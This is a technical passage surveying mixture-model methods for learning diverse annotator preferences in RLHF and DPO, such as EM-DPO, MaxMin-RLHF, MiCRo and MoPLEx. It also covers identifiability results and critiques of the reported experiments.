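The idea predates language models. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour, such as recorded driving, whereas preference learning uses choices between outputs. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babes, Marivate and colleagues (2011) considered demonstrations from people with different aims, without labels showing which aim each demonstration reflected. Their E-step computes how probable each demonstration is under each candidate reward function by multiplying the probabilities of the actions taken. Their M-step refits each reward function to all the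 demonstrations, weighted by those probabilities. They tested the approach in a simple highway-driving simulator.

With one annotator's set of labels in place of each demonstration, this becomes the soft version of the algorithm used for language models. The main practical difference is the amount of evidence. A demonstration may contain hundreds of actions, whereas a preference label is a single two-way choice, so an annotator with few labels is much harder to assign to a group than a driver is.

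Babes and colleagues' method needs the number of intentions in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed that requirement by using a Dirichlet process as a prior. The prior puts each new demonstration in an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or in a new one with probability proportional to a constant. The method then infers the number of clusters from the data, but the constant still affects the result. If it equals 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 5 for 60 demonstrations and about 9 for 6,000.

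In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) address the problem of bad starting points by clustering the demonstrations by their features and starting EM from the result. They prove that this warm start is already close to the best set of reward functions if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently distinct. In their benchmark, it helped EM avoid poor local optima.

### Hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF

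Chakraborty and colleagues use the simplest version for preference data. The developer chooses the number of groups and supplies that many initial reward models. The algorithm then repeats two steps until it meets a convergence criterion:

1. For each annotator, compute $L_{ik}$ under every reward model, and assign the annotator to the model for which it is largest.
2. Refit each reward model, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, to the labels of the annotators assigned to it.

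This is *hard* assignment, because each annotator belongs entirely to one group in each round. It takes little compute, since each label trains only one model per round. It also ignores the group shares $\eta_k$, so an annotator whose labels fit two models almost equally well is assigned to the one that fits slightly better, even if the other group is ten times as common.

The output is a set of reward functions. Chakraborty and colleagues pass these to a separate reinforcement-learning stage that trains a policy for the worst-off group.

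### Soft assignment in EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, skips the reward models and trains one policy per group. As with ordinary DPO, a policy's log-ratios to the reference policy serve as rewards, so each policy can also assign a probability to a label. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Make $K$ copies of the reference policy and set every share $\eta_k$ to $1/K$.
2. For each annotator, compute the weight on each group:

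$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell L_{i\ell}}$$

3. Set each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators.
4. Train policy $k$ with the DPO loss on everybody's labels, multiplying each label's loss by its annotator's weight $\gamma_{ik}$.
5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds (five in their experiments), output the policies and the weights.

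If followed literally, step 1 would prevent the algorithm from finding any groups. Identical policies all give a label the same probability, so every annotator gets a weight of $1/K$ on every group, and step 4 then trains all the policies on the same weighted data. To break the tie in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues start from a K-means clustering of the annotators, and they suggest demographic information or a language model's judgements as alternatives. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to how it is initialized.

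Their derivation multiplies the log-ratios by the KL coefficient $\beta$ when computing label probabilities, but the printed algorithm omits $\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, so implementing the algorithm as printed would make every reward gap ten times too large and push many of the weights close to 0 or 1.

The algorithm also accepts a choice among three or more responses. The Bradley–Terry probability then becomes the exponential of the chosen response's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the responses' rewards.

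### One annotator under both rules

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and an annotator has supplied three labels. Under reward function 1 the labels have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Under reward function 2 they have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are

$$L_1 = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.224, \qquad L_2 = 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.072$$

so the soft weight on group 1 is $0.224/(0.224+0.072) \approx 0.76$. In the M-step, each of the three labels counts 0.76 towards reward function 1 and 0.24 towards reward function 2. Hard assignment gives group 1 a weight of 1, and reward function 2 learns nothing from this annotator.

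The third label fits reward function 2 better, but it gets the same weights as the other two because the model assumes that all three came from one person with one reward function. The soft weights also depend on how common each group is. If group 2 were ten times as common as group 1, the weight on group 1 would drop to 0.24, while Chakraborty and colleagues' rule would still assign the annotator to group 1.

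With enough labels, the two rules agree. If the annotator supplied 30 labels in the same pattern, the odds in favour of group 1 would be about 85,000 to 1. The choice between hard and soft assignment therefore matters mostly for annotators who have supplied few labels, and for groups that differ only slightly.

In those cases hard assignment tends to exaggerate differences. If everyone in a large population is undecided and answers three similar questions by tossing a coin, hard assignment can split them into people who picked the first option at least twice and people who picked it at most once. The first cluster picked it 75% of the time on average and the second 25%, and refitting leaves the split unchanged. The result would be two opposed groups that don't exist in the population. The mixture likelihood is highest when both groups are at 50%, so soft EM's best solution would make the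 two reward functions identical. More labels per person help hard assignment here too. With 31 questions each, the two averages would be about 57% and 43%.

### Clustering with DPO and random annotators

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also use hard assignment, and they write down the quantity it maximises:

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{k} \; \log L_{ik}$$

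Here $N$ is the number of annotators. The inner maximum replaces the weighted sum in the mixture likelihood, so each annotator affects the objective only through the reward function that fits them best.

Their practical algorithm, ClusterDPO, trains policies directly, as EM-DPO does. It picks $K$ annotators at random and trains one starting policy on each annotator's labels. In every later round it picks $K$ annotators at random, assigns each to the policy that best explains their labels, and runs a few optimisation steps on those annotators' data. It assigns all the annotators to policies only at the end. Each round takes much less compute than a pass through the whole dataset, but the updates are noisier.

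Starting each policy from a single annotator breaks the tie between policies, but it doesn't ensure that every group gets a policy. With two equal groups, both starting annotators come from the same group half the time. With a 10:1 split, this happens about 83% of the time. With four equal groups, the chance of drawing one annotator from each is only 9%. Later reassignments can repair a bad start, but small groups are the most likely to begin without their own policy.

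Park and colleagues tested clustering on real people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They fitted two clusters of reward models to data from the five workers who had labelled the most, using 5,373 training comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B as the base model and most of its layers frozen, the clustered reward models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model (p < 0.006). This is evidence that clustering can improve prediction for real annotators. It is weaker evidence that clustering can find groups, because five people with thousands of labels each are easy to tell apart, and nobody knows whether they form two groups.

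### When each pair has its own group

Because Shen and colleagues work without annotator records, the hidden group in their method, MiCRo, belongs to the preference pair, with shares that depend on the prompt:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

A small network, the router, produces the mixture weights $f_k(x)$. The $K$ reward functions are separate final layers, or heads, on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. Shen and colleagues train the heads and the router together by gradient descent on the likelihood, with an extra term that penalizes putting all the weight on one head.

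The gradient includes the weights an E-step would compute, without a separate E-step. Each pair contributes its ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient to head $k$, multiplied by the probability that this head generated the pair. That probability is the soft weight for an annotator with a single label. If we treat the three labels in the example above as separate pairs with equal mixture weights, their weights on reward function 1 are 0.73, 0.64 and 0.40, so the third label now counts mostly towards reward function 2. This helps if the person's standards changed with the subject, but otherwise it loses evidence.

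The heads learned different standards. Shen and colleagues trained on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a criterion such as clarity or humour, but withheld the criteria from the mixture model. One of the ten heads ranked 100% of the clarity test pairs correctly but only 33% of the creativity pairs, while another got 90% on creativity and 28% on clarity. Taking the best head for each criterion gave an average accuracy of 92%, compared with 66% for a single reward function. On HelpSteer2, the accuracies were 81% and 76%. Letting the mixture weights depend on the prompt, instead of fixing them, improved the best-head accuracy by 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2.

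However, picking the best head for each criterion uses the test labels. When the router chose the head instead, given a description of the criterion and trained on 50 labelled examples of each, average accuracy on RPR was 82%. So roughly ten points of the potential gain depended on knowing which reward function applied.

Shen and colleagues motivate the mixture with a theorem that a single Bradley–Terry model has an "irreducible error" when subpopulations differ. Their proof relies only on the model giving one probability for each pair. A mixture with no information about who is choosing also gives one probability for each pair, so the same lower bound applies to it. Separate reward functions reduce this error only when other information, such as the person's earlier choices or a stated criterion, indicates which one to use.

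### Recovery of simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether hard assignment finds known groups. They fitted two reward models to an equal mix of 60 simulated training users. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right cluster. The researchers report similar results on all three of their datasets.

The algorithm clearly works under these conditions, but they are easy. The two groups were the same size, the developer knew there were two, and the simulated users followed contrasting instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the group ratio up to 10:1, but only to test the single pooled reward model. They don't report whether EM would still find the smaller group at 10:1, which is the more important question for minorities.

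Chidambaram and colleagues tried a harder case, with four groups of unequal size whose answers overlap. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results on politics, religion and economics, and simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). The training set had 1,500 users with 32 questions each, or 48,000 preference pairs, and the test set had 400 users. For each pair, they drew the preferred answer from the country's survey distribution and picked the rejected one at random from the other options. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question, and the test used wordings held out from training.

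They compared EM-DPO with three alternatives, all based on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. Ordinary DPO trains one policy on all the data. The embedding-clusters method groups users by applying K-means to the average text embedding of each user's preferred answers, then runs DPO separately on each cluster. Chidambaram and colleagues call this baseline "Cluster DPO", but it is unrelated to Park and colleagues' algorithm. Known-country DPO trains one policy per country using the true labels.

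| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin, ordinary DPO | 0.613 | 1.139 | 1.187 | 1.187 |
| Reward margin, embedding clusters | 0.750 | 1.228 | 1.307 | 1.163 |
| Reward margin, EM-DPO | 0.853 | 1.474 | 1.558 | 1.617 |
| Reward margin, known countries | 0.733 | 1.302 | 1.233 | 1.183 |
| Accuracy, ordinary DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, embedding clusters | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
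| Accuracy, EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, known countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

The reward margin is the average amount by which a policy's implied reward for the chosen answer exceeds that for the rejected one. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implied reward. EM-DPO has the largest margin for all four countries, but its accuracy is lower than ordinary DPO's for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy over the four countries is 73.5%, against 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 73.3% for the embedding clusters.

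Accuracy is a better guide than the margin here, because the margin also grows when a policy becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. On one question, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. The correct reward gap is $\log(84/13)$, or about 1.9. A policy that inflated the gap to 5 would get a larger average margin on this pair but describe Mexican opinion less well.

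The scoring also favours methods with more policies. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues report the highest margin that any of a method's policies achieves on that country's test data. EM-DPO has four policies, the embedding clusters have two and ordinary DPO has one.

EM-DPO's margins even exceed those of the policies trained on known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found further structure within the countries. That seems unlikely, because the simulation draws answers for everyone in a country from the same distribution, so there are no subgroups to find. A simpler explanation is that EM-DPO's policies are more confident.

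The accuracy differences may be noise. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples, and if each figure was computed from that many, its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. Even perfect knowledge of the countries raised average accuracy by only one point over ordinary DPO, so this dataset leaves little room for any clustering method to help.

### Preferences that don't form clean groups

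Suppose annotators differ in how often they pick the shorter of two replies, and their personal rates are spread evenly between 10% and 90%. Given plenty of labels, hard assignment with two groups would split the population at 50%, with an average rate of 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Two nearly identical people at 49% and 51% would get very different reward functions, and neither function would describe them well. Using more groups would shrink the gaps between them, but the boundaries would still be arbitrary.

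Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems. This defence is fair if the aim is to predict choices, but weaker if a developer then promises to protect the worst-off group, because who belongs to that group depends on where the algorithm happened to divide the continuum. Methods that describe each annotator by a personal mix of shared reward functions avoid dividing annotators into discrete groups.

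Groups may also disagree on only some topics. If Ana's and Ben's groups differ about religion but agree about cooking, their cooking labels have the same probability under both reward functions and cancel out of the membership weights. An annotator with 30 labels might therefore have only two that help identify their group. Separate reward models would also each have to learn about cooking from only part of the data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the policies can share some of their parameters, which reduces this waste.

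Divisions that cut across each other are harder to model. If people split over religion, and independently over whether they like long answers, a model that assigns each person to one group needs four groups to describe them. Ten independent two-way splits would need 1,024. MiCRo handles such divisions better because its weights can favour one pair of heads on religious prompts and another on technical ones. But it can't use what it learned about Ben's taste in one conversation to predict his choices in the next, unless somebody supplies that information as context.

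### Choosing the number of groups

The likelihood on the training data can't determine the number of groups, $K$, because adding a group never lowers the maximum likelihood. Park and colleagues' bound on the reward lost by clustering has one term that grows with $K$, because more reward functions have to be estimated, and another that shrinks with $K$, because people within a cluster become more alike. The estimation term falls slowly as each person provides more comparisons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving its contribution to the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons per person.

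In practice, developers try several values for the number of groups on held-out data. Chidambaram and colleagues did so with validation data from each country and chose four, because the margins peaked there or rose only slightly afterwards, while accuracy showed no trend. The match with the number of countries is weak evidence that the procedure works, because it also chose four for a dataset they had simulated from three personalities. The procedure also requires extensive preference data from a varied set of users, which the developer may lack. Memory is another limit, since EM-DPO's use of it grows in proportion to the number of groups.

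Shen and colleagues found that too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm because the router gave the redundant ones little weight. However, they measured the best head for each criterion, and adding heads seldom makes the best one worse. Extra groups are riskier when every inferred group gets equal protection, because a spurious cluster of unusual labels would then count as much as a real one.

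### Careless annotators and genuine disagreement

An annotator who clicks at random chooses each label with probability 0.5. If $K$ is larger than the number of real groups, EM may put these annotators in a group of their own with a nearly flat reward function. Otherwise it spreads them over the real groups, which weakens the preferences it estimates for those groups. For example, if a group's genuine members pick one reply 88% of the time, but a fifth of the annotators assigned to the group answer at random, the observed rate falls to 80% and the fitted reward gap falls from 2 to 1.4.

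An older family of EM methods assumes that all disagreement is of this kind. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) models clinicians who record different answers about the same patient. The E-step estimates the hidden variable, which is the true answer for each patient, from the clinicians' reports, giving more weight to reliable clinicians. The M-step re-estimates how often each clinician errs. In the mixture models above, the hidden variable is instead the annotator's group, and there is no single true answer for everybody.

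Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) brought annotator reliability to paired comparisons in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. In their model there is one shared reward function, and annotator $i$ follows it with probability $q_i$ and reverses it otherwise:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = q_i\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + (1-q_i)\,\sigma\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)$$

A value near 1 means the annotator is reliable, 0.5 means they answer at random, and a value near 0 means they systematically give the wrong answer. Suppose the shared reward favours the religious reply by 2. An annotator with $q_i = 0$ then picks it 12% of the time, just as Ben does. The reliability model and a two-group mixture therefore fit Ben's choices on this pair equally well. The mixture gives him a separate reward function, but the reliability model treats his answers as systematically wrong, so each of his votes for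 the secular reply counts as evidence that the religious one is better.

A developer can detect people who answer at random by repeating questions, or by checking whether an inferred group's reward function predicts its members' held-out labels, since random answers can't be predicted. Neither test identifies an annotator who misread the instructions and applied the wrong rule throughout, because that person is as consistent as Ben. To tell them apart, the developer has to consider what the annotators were asked. A consistent minority is probably mistaken if they were asked which of two sums is correct, but may not be when judging which reply would better comfort a bereaved person.

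## When comparison data can reveal the groups

A mixture model can predict everyone's choices perfectly and still describe the wrong groups, because a different set of groups might have produced the same choices. A model is *identifiable* if this can't happen. Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution of the data when the group shares and reward functions have the values $\theta$. The model is identifiable at the true value $\theta^*$ if no other $\theta$ gives $P_\theta = P_{\theta^*}$. Two values of $\theta$ count as the same if they differ only in the names of the groups or by a constant added to all of a group's rewards, which doesn't affect choices.

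Identifiability is separate from having enough data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, suppose that we know every choice probability exactly, and ask whether only one set of parameters fits. If Ana happens to pick the religious reply nine times out of ten, we will overestimate her reward gap, but more of her choices will correct the estimate. However, Saravanan and colleagues proved that no number of anonymous votes can distinguish undecided people from two opposed camps.

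Even when we know what the groups are, we can still put a person in the wrong one. Suppose we know that half the population is like Ana and half like Ben. If we guess each person's group from a single vote, we will be right 81% of the time. Polling more people won't improve that figure, but asking each person more questions will.

### Opposite preferences that look like indifference

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this failure can extend to every prompt at once under a linear reward, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \psi(x,y)$. As before, $\psi(x,y)$ lists features of the response, such as its length and how religious it is. The preference vector $w$ contains one person's weights on them. (They write $\beta$ for $w$, but $\beta$ already stands for the KL coefficient here.)

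Suppose half of all users have the preference vector $w$, the other half have $-w$, and each user makes one choice between two responses. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(w\cdot\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta) = \tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$. This holds for every prompt and every pair, so the votes look exactly as if everyone were indifferent. They would also look the same if the preferences were ten times stronger, or if people disagreed about length instead of religion.

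This problem also arises when the camps differ in size. If 60% of users have $w$ and 40% have $-w$, the first response wins with probability $0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(w\cdot\Delta)$. A population with 20% at $w$ and 80% indifferent gives the same formula. In general, people with opposite vectors cancel out, so the probabilities of single two-way choices depend only on how much larger one camp is than the other. A developer who assumed the second population would see no objection to a policy that always follows $w$, although 40% of users want the opposite.

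Zhang and colleagues prove that two-way choices by unconnected people identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups for almost all parameter values, as long as the choices cover every pair from at least five fixed responses. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a line drawn across a page. Counting unknowns shows why five responses are needed. With five, each group has four reward gaps, so with the group share there are nine unknowns, and the ten pairs supply ten probabilities. With four, there are seven unknowns but only six pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that two-way comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences, whatever the size of the dataset, but that is too strong if people fall into a few distinct groups, because exact opposites are rare.

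However, identifying the groups takes a great deal of data when a population is close to an exception. If two equal camps have reward gaps of 2 and −1.8, the first response wins 51.1% of the time. It would take about 8,000 votes on that pair just to distinguish the result from a coin toss, and many more to work out what the camps want. Cancellation is also normal when preferences lie on a continuum. For example, if tastes for brevity follow a bell curve centred on zero, each preference is balanced by an equal and opposite one, so votes on every pair split evenly however wide the curve is.

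### Several choices from the same person

One remedy is to collect many varied comparisons from each person. Under the linear model, the log-odds of a person's choice equal $w \cdot \Delta$. With $d$ features, $d$ comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent give $d$ equations that determine $w$ uniquely. Solving them requires the person's exact choice probabilities, so in practice it takes many more than $d$ labels. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that realistic reward models have very many features, so most annotators could not realistically provide enough comparisons.

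Recovering the groups takes much less data than recovering every individual. With two kinds of people and one pair of replies, one of them religious, there are three unknowns: the first group's share of the population, and each group's probability of picking the religious reply. One vote per person gives one number, the religious reply's overall vote share. A second vote gives the fraction of people who pick it twice, and a third gives the fraction who pick it three times.

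Two votes per person are therefore not enough to reveal the groups. An equal mix of Anas and Bens gives the same two-vote results as a population in which 30% of people pick the religious reply 89% of the time and 70% pick it 22% of the time. With three votes per person, the results differ slightly, with 19.6% of the first population and 22.1% of the second picking the religious reply all three times. Zhang and colleagues note that tensor decomposition, an established technique for mixtures of ranking models, also needs at least three comparisons from the same type of user.

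The calculation treats a person's votes as independent once we know their group. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, so asking similar questions is safer than asking identical ones.

### One choice among three responses

When each person answers only once, offering a third reply can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose one camp values a religious reply at 2, a neutral reply at 0 and a secular reply at −2, and an equally large camp has the opposite rewards. Comparisons between any two replies split 50–50, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But if people choose among all three, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, each camp picks the neutral reply only 12% of the time, whereas indifferent people would pick it 33% of the time. The neutral reply's share also indicates how strongly the camps disagree, since halving the rewards raises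 it to 24%.

A 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues generalises this. Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for language models: under a linear reward, one choice per person among three or more responses identifies the whole distribution of preference vectors, even a continuous one. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Extreme preferences are rare.** The moments of the distribution must be finite and must not grow too fast (the Carleman condition). Bell curves satisfy this, and so does any finite set of groups.
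- **Responses vary in every feature.** Their feature vectors must fill an open region around zero. Annotators must therefore see responses that are slightly or considerably more religious, for example, at every combination of length and style.
- **What people see doesn't depend on what they want.** This extends the mixture model's assumption about prompts to responses, so it also fails if the chatbot has already adapted its replies to each user.
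- **Each choice set has at least three responses.**

The variation condition is hard to meet. No finite dataset fills an open region, and the similar replies that chatbots often produce vary far less than the condition requires. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the relevant features in advance, whereas a neural reward model learns them from the data. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question.

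The choice rule is a less obvious weakness. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), explains that the rule assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Critics cite the red bus–blue bus problem, in which commuters are split evenly between a car and a red bus. Adding an otherwise identical blue bus shouldn't make them abandon the car. Near-duplicate responses can cause the same problem. Suppose everyone is indifferent between religious and secular replies, but two of the three replies are almost identical secular ones. People might then pick the religious reply half the time and each secular reply a quarter of the time. Under the assumed rule, two firmly opposed camps would produce the same shares, and every pair would split evenly in both cases, so the method could report a conflict that doesn't exist.

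### Rankings of a fixed set of responses

Annotators can also rank several responses. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by building them from the top. At each step, the next response comes from those that remain, with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The probability of a ranking of $m$ responses is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{e^{r(y_t)} + e^{r(y_{t+1})} + \cdots + e^{r(y_m)}}$$

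With $m = 2$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a mixture of $k$ Plackett–Luce models, each of $k$ groups has its own rewards, and the probability of a ranking is the average of its probabilities under each group's model, weighted by the groups' shares.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce models, one per group, is not identifiable from rankings of $m$ responses when $m \le 2k-1$. Rankings of three responses therefore can't guarantee the recovery of two groups, and rankings of seven can't guarantee the recovery of four. For two groups, four or more responses are always enough.

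The proof by Zhao and colleagues considers $2k$ possible groups that disagree about one response and treat all the others as equal. For such a group, a ranking's probability depends only on which of the $m$ positions the disputed response takes, so $m$ numbers describe the group completely. When $m$ is smaller than $2k$, any $2k$ lists of $m$ numbers are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of the lists, with both positive and negative weights, is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two different mixtures with the same distribution of rankings. They choose the weights so that exactly $k$ groups end up on each side.

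For example, suppose people rank one religious reply and two secular replies, and everyone values the two secular replies equally. In one population, a 70% majority ranks the religious reply first 30% of the time, and the 30% minority ranks it first 70% of the time. In another, an 80% majority ranks it first half the time, and the 20% minority ranks it first only 10% of the time. Apart from small differences due to rounding the group shares, the religious reply comes first in 42% of rankings, second in 30% and last in 28% in both populations. A developer who wanted to protect the minority couldn't tell from these rankings whether it likes or dislikes the religious reply.

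Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a simpler illustration with four responses and no noise. Half of the annotators rank them $A \succ B \succ C \succ D$ and half rank them $B \succ A \succ D \succ C$. In an alternative population, half rank them $A \succ B \succ D \succ C$ and half $B \succ A \succ C \succ D$. If each person ranks only three of the responses, the two populations give identical results. For instance, rankings of $A$, $C$ and $D$ split evenly between $A \succ C \succ D$ and $A \succ D \succ C$ in both. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer $A$ to $B$ also prefer $C$ to $D$, which a ranking of all four responses shows. Asking the same person both questions separately would work equally well, since a long ranking is a set of comparisons by one person.

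Zhao and colleagues point out that this limit affects an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Since $5 \le 7$, a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. For longer rankings, with $m \ge 6$, they prove identifiability for almost all parameter values if $k$ is at most $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$, which allows 6 groups with eight responses and 24 with ten.

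This is compatible with Fox and colleagues' theorem that a choice among three responses is enough for any number of groups, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Zhao and colleagues consider a fixed set of responses, to which each group can attach any rewards, so collecting more rankings only measures the same few frequencies more precisely. Fox and colleagues assume that one preference vector governs a person's choices across many different sets, so each new set adds information without adding unknowns. In the example with two secular replies, making the religious reply twice as religious would double every reward gap. The religious reply would then come first in 47% of rankings in one population and 54% in the other.

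Real reward models are neural networks, which connect rewards across prompts but not through a short list of known features, so neither theorem establishes whether they can recover the groups.

### A test with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-choice idea on simulated people. They used MPI, a dataset of 990 short self-descriptions, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. They defined three personalities as lists of weights on the traits:

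- P1, with weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), is 30% of users.
- P2, with the exact opposite weights, is another 30%.
- P3, with weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0), is the remaining 40%.

Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best policy for each personality. The methods are the same as in the test on national surveys.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
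| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Embedding clusters, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Embedding clusters, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The two-option results fit the theory. P1 and P2 have opposite preferences that cancel out, so the votes look as if 40% of users were P3 and everyone else were indifferent. EM-DPO predicts P3's choices fairly well, but those of P1 and P2 only a little better than chance. Adding a third option raises its accuracy to 58.4% for both P1 and P2, but lowers it slightly for P3.

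This is modest support, because accuracy for P1 and P2 remains about 18 points below that of policies trained on known personalities, even though the groups are recoverable in principle by the theorem. Part of the gain may also arise because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two. The embedding clusters also improved slightly with three options, and that method doesn't use the mixture likelihood.

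### Lengthening rankings with generated responses

Li and colleagues try to avoid the Plackett–Luce limit without more work from annotators. Their method, MoPLEx, has the base language model write extra responses to each prompt and places these, in no particular order, below all the responses that people ranked. It then fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to the longer rankings by EM. It calculates exact scores for only a few responses at a time and estimates the rest from gradients, which cuts running time and memory by up to a factor of three.

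MoPLEx assumes that every annotator would rank the generated responses last. To check this, Li and colleagues scored generated responses with ranking models trained on each criterion in UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. Over 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two. Up to 19% therefore did not rank last, and the scores came from models rather than human annotators.

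The experiments tested the method on two datasets. UltraFeedback provided rankings of four responses on each of four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, with each criterion treated as a group. Persona provided pairwise comparisons by 12 simulated demographic profiles.

| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, best earlier method | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Clustering accuracy, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
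| Ranking accuracy, best earlier method | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Ranking accuracy, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The gain in clustering accuracy is 43.7 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 37.5 on Persona. The gain in ranking accuracy averages 15.2 points across the two datasets. Li and colleagues' summary gives the gains as percentages and mistakenly describes 43.7 as an average over the datasets.

The generated responses probably aren't the main reason for the large gains. When Li and colleagues removed these responses, ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback fell only from 75.0% to 70.7%, still well above the earlier methods. Adding generated responses also can't make an unidentifiable mixture identifiable. If two populations produce the same distribution of original rankings, adding machine-written text to the bottom of every ranking leaves their distributions equal. Li and colleagues' proof of identifiability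 relies on the frequencies of rankings with generated responses at the top, but their method never produces such rankings.

The 57% accuracy on Persona also needs another explanation. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so if the 12 profiles were equally common and the texts contained no clues about them, no method could assign more than 2 in 12 comparisons, or 17%, to the right profile. Unless a few profiles dominate the data, the accuracy must come partly from differences between the texts that different profiles saw. The result may be useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that choices alone revealed the groups.

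### What anonymous labels can still teach

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous two-way labels are not enough even when the goal is to rank responses by average reward rather than to identify the groups. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to every continuous model of choice. In one of their proofs, they multiply everyone's rewards by a large number, then add indifferent people until the average reward returns to its original value. If everyone prefers a response by 1, it wins 73% of votes. If one person in 100 prefers it by 100 and the rest are indifferent, it wins 50.5%. If one person in 10,000 prefers it by 10,000, it wins 50.005%, and telling that apart from a tie would take about 400 million votes. Since there is no limit on how strong preferences can be, no fixed number of labels is enough.

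Linking even two labels to the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues use the excess of repeated votes in such pairs to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, then use that estimate to approximately correct the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

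Anonymous labels can also be a starting point for learning about new users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated control tasks, such as driving and operating a kitchen robot. The method represents each recorded behaviour as a vector, subtracts the rejected behaviour from the chosen one in every comparison, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. It keeps both signs of every direction, because the analysis can't distinguish a preference from its opposite. A new user then answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best explain the answers.

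The crowd's labels have little effect on the directions. Reversing a label just flips the sign of a difference, so labels affect the directions only through the average difference, which is zero if opposite preferences cancel out. The directions mostly describe how the recorded behaviours vary, and most of the information about what the new user prefers comes from that user's answers.

Kalra and colleagues compared this with a version that used annotator identities to learn the vectors. In the hardest kitchen task, which had four possible goals, the anonymous version predicted 72% of new users' held-out choices and the version with identities predicted 78%. But policies trained on the resulting rewards completed the user's preferred task 4.6% of the time without identities and 66.1% with them. Rewards learned from anonymous data can therefore predict held-out choices reasonably well and still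 be nearly useless for training a policy.

### What data collectors should record

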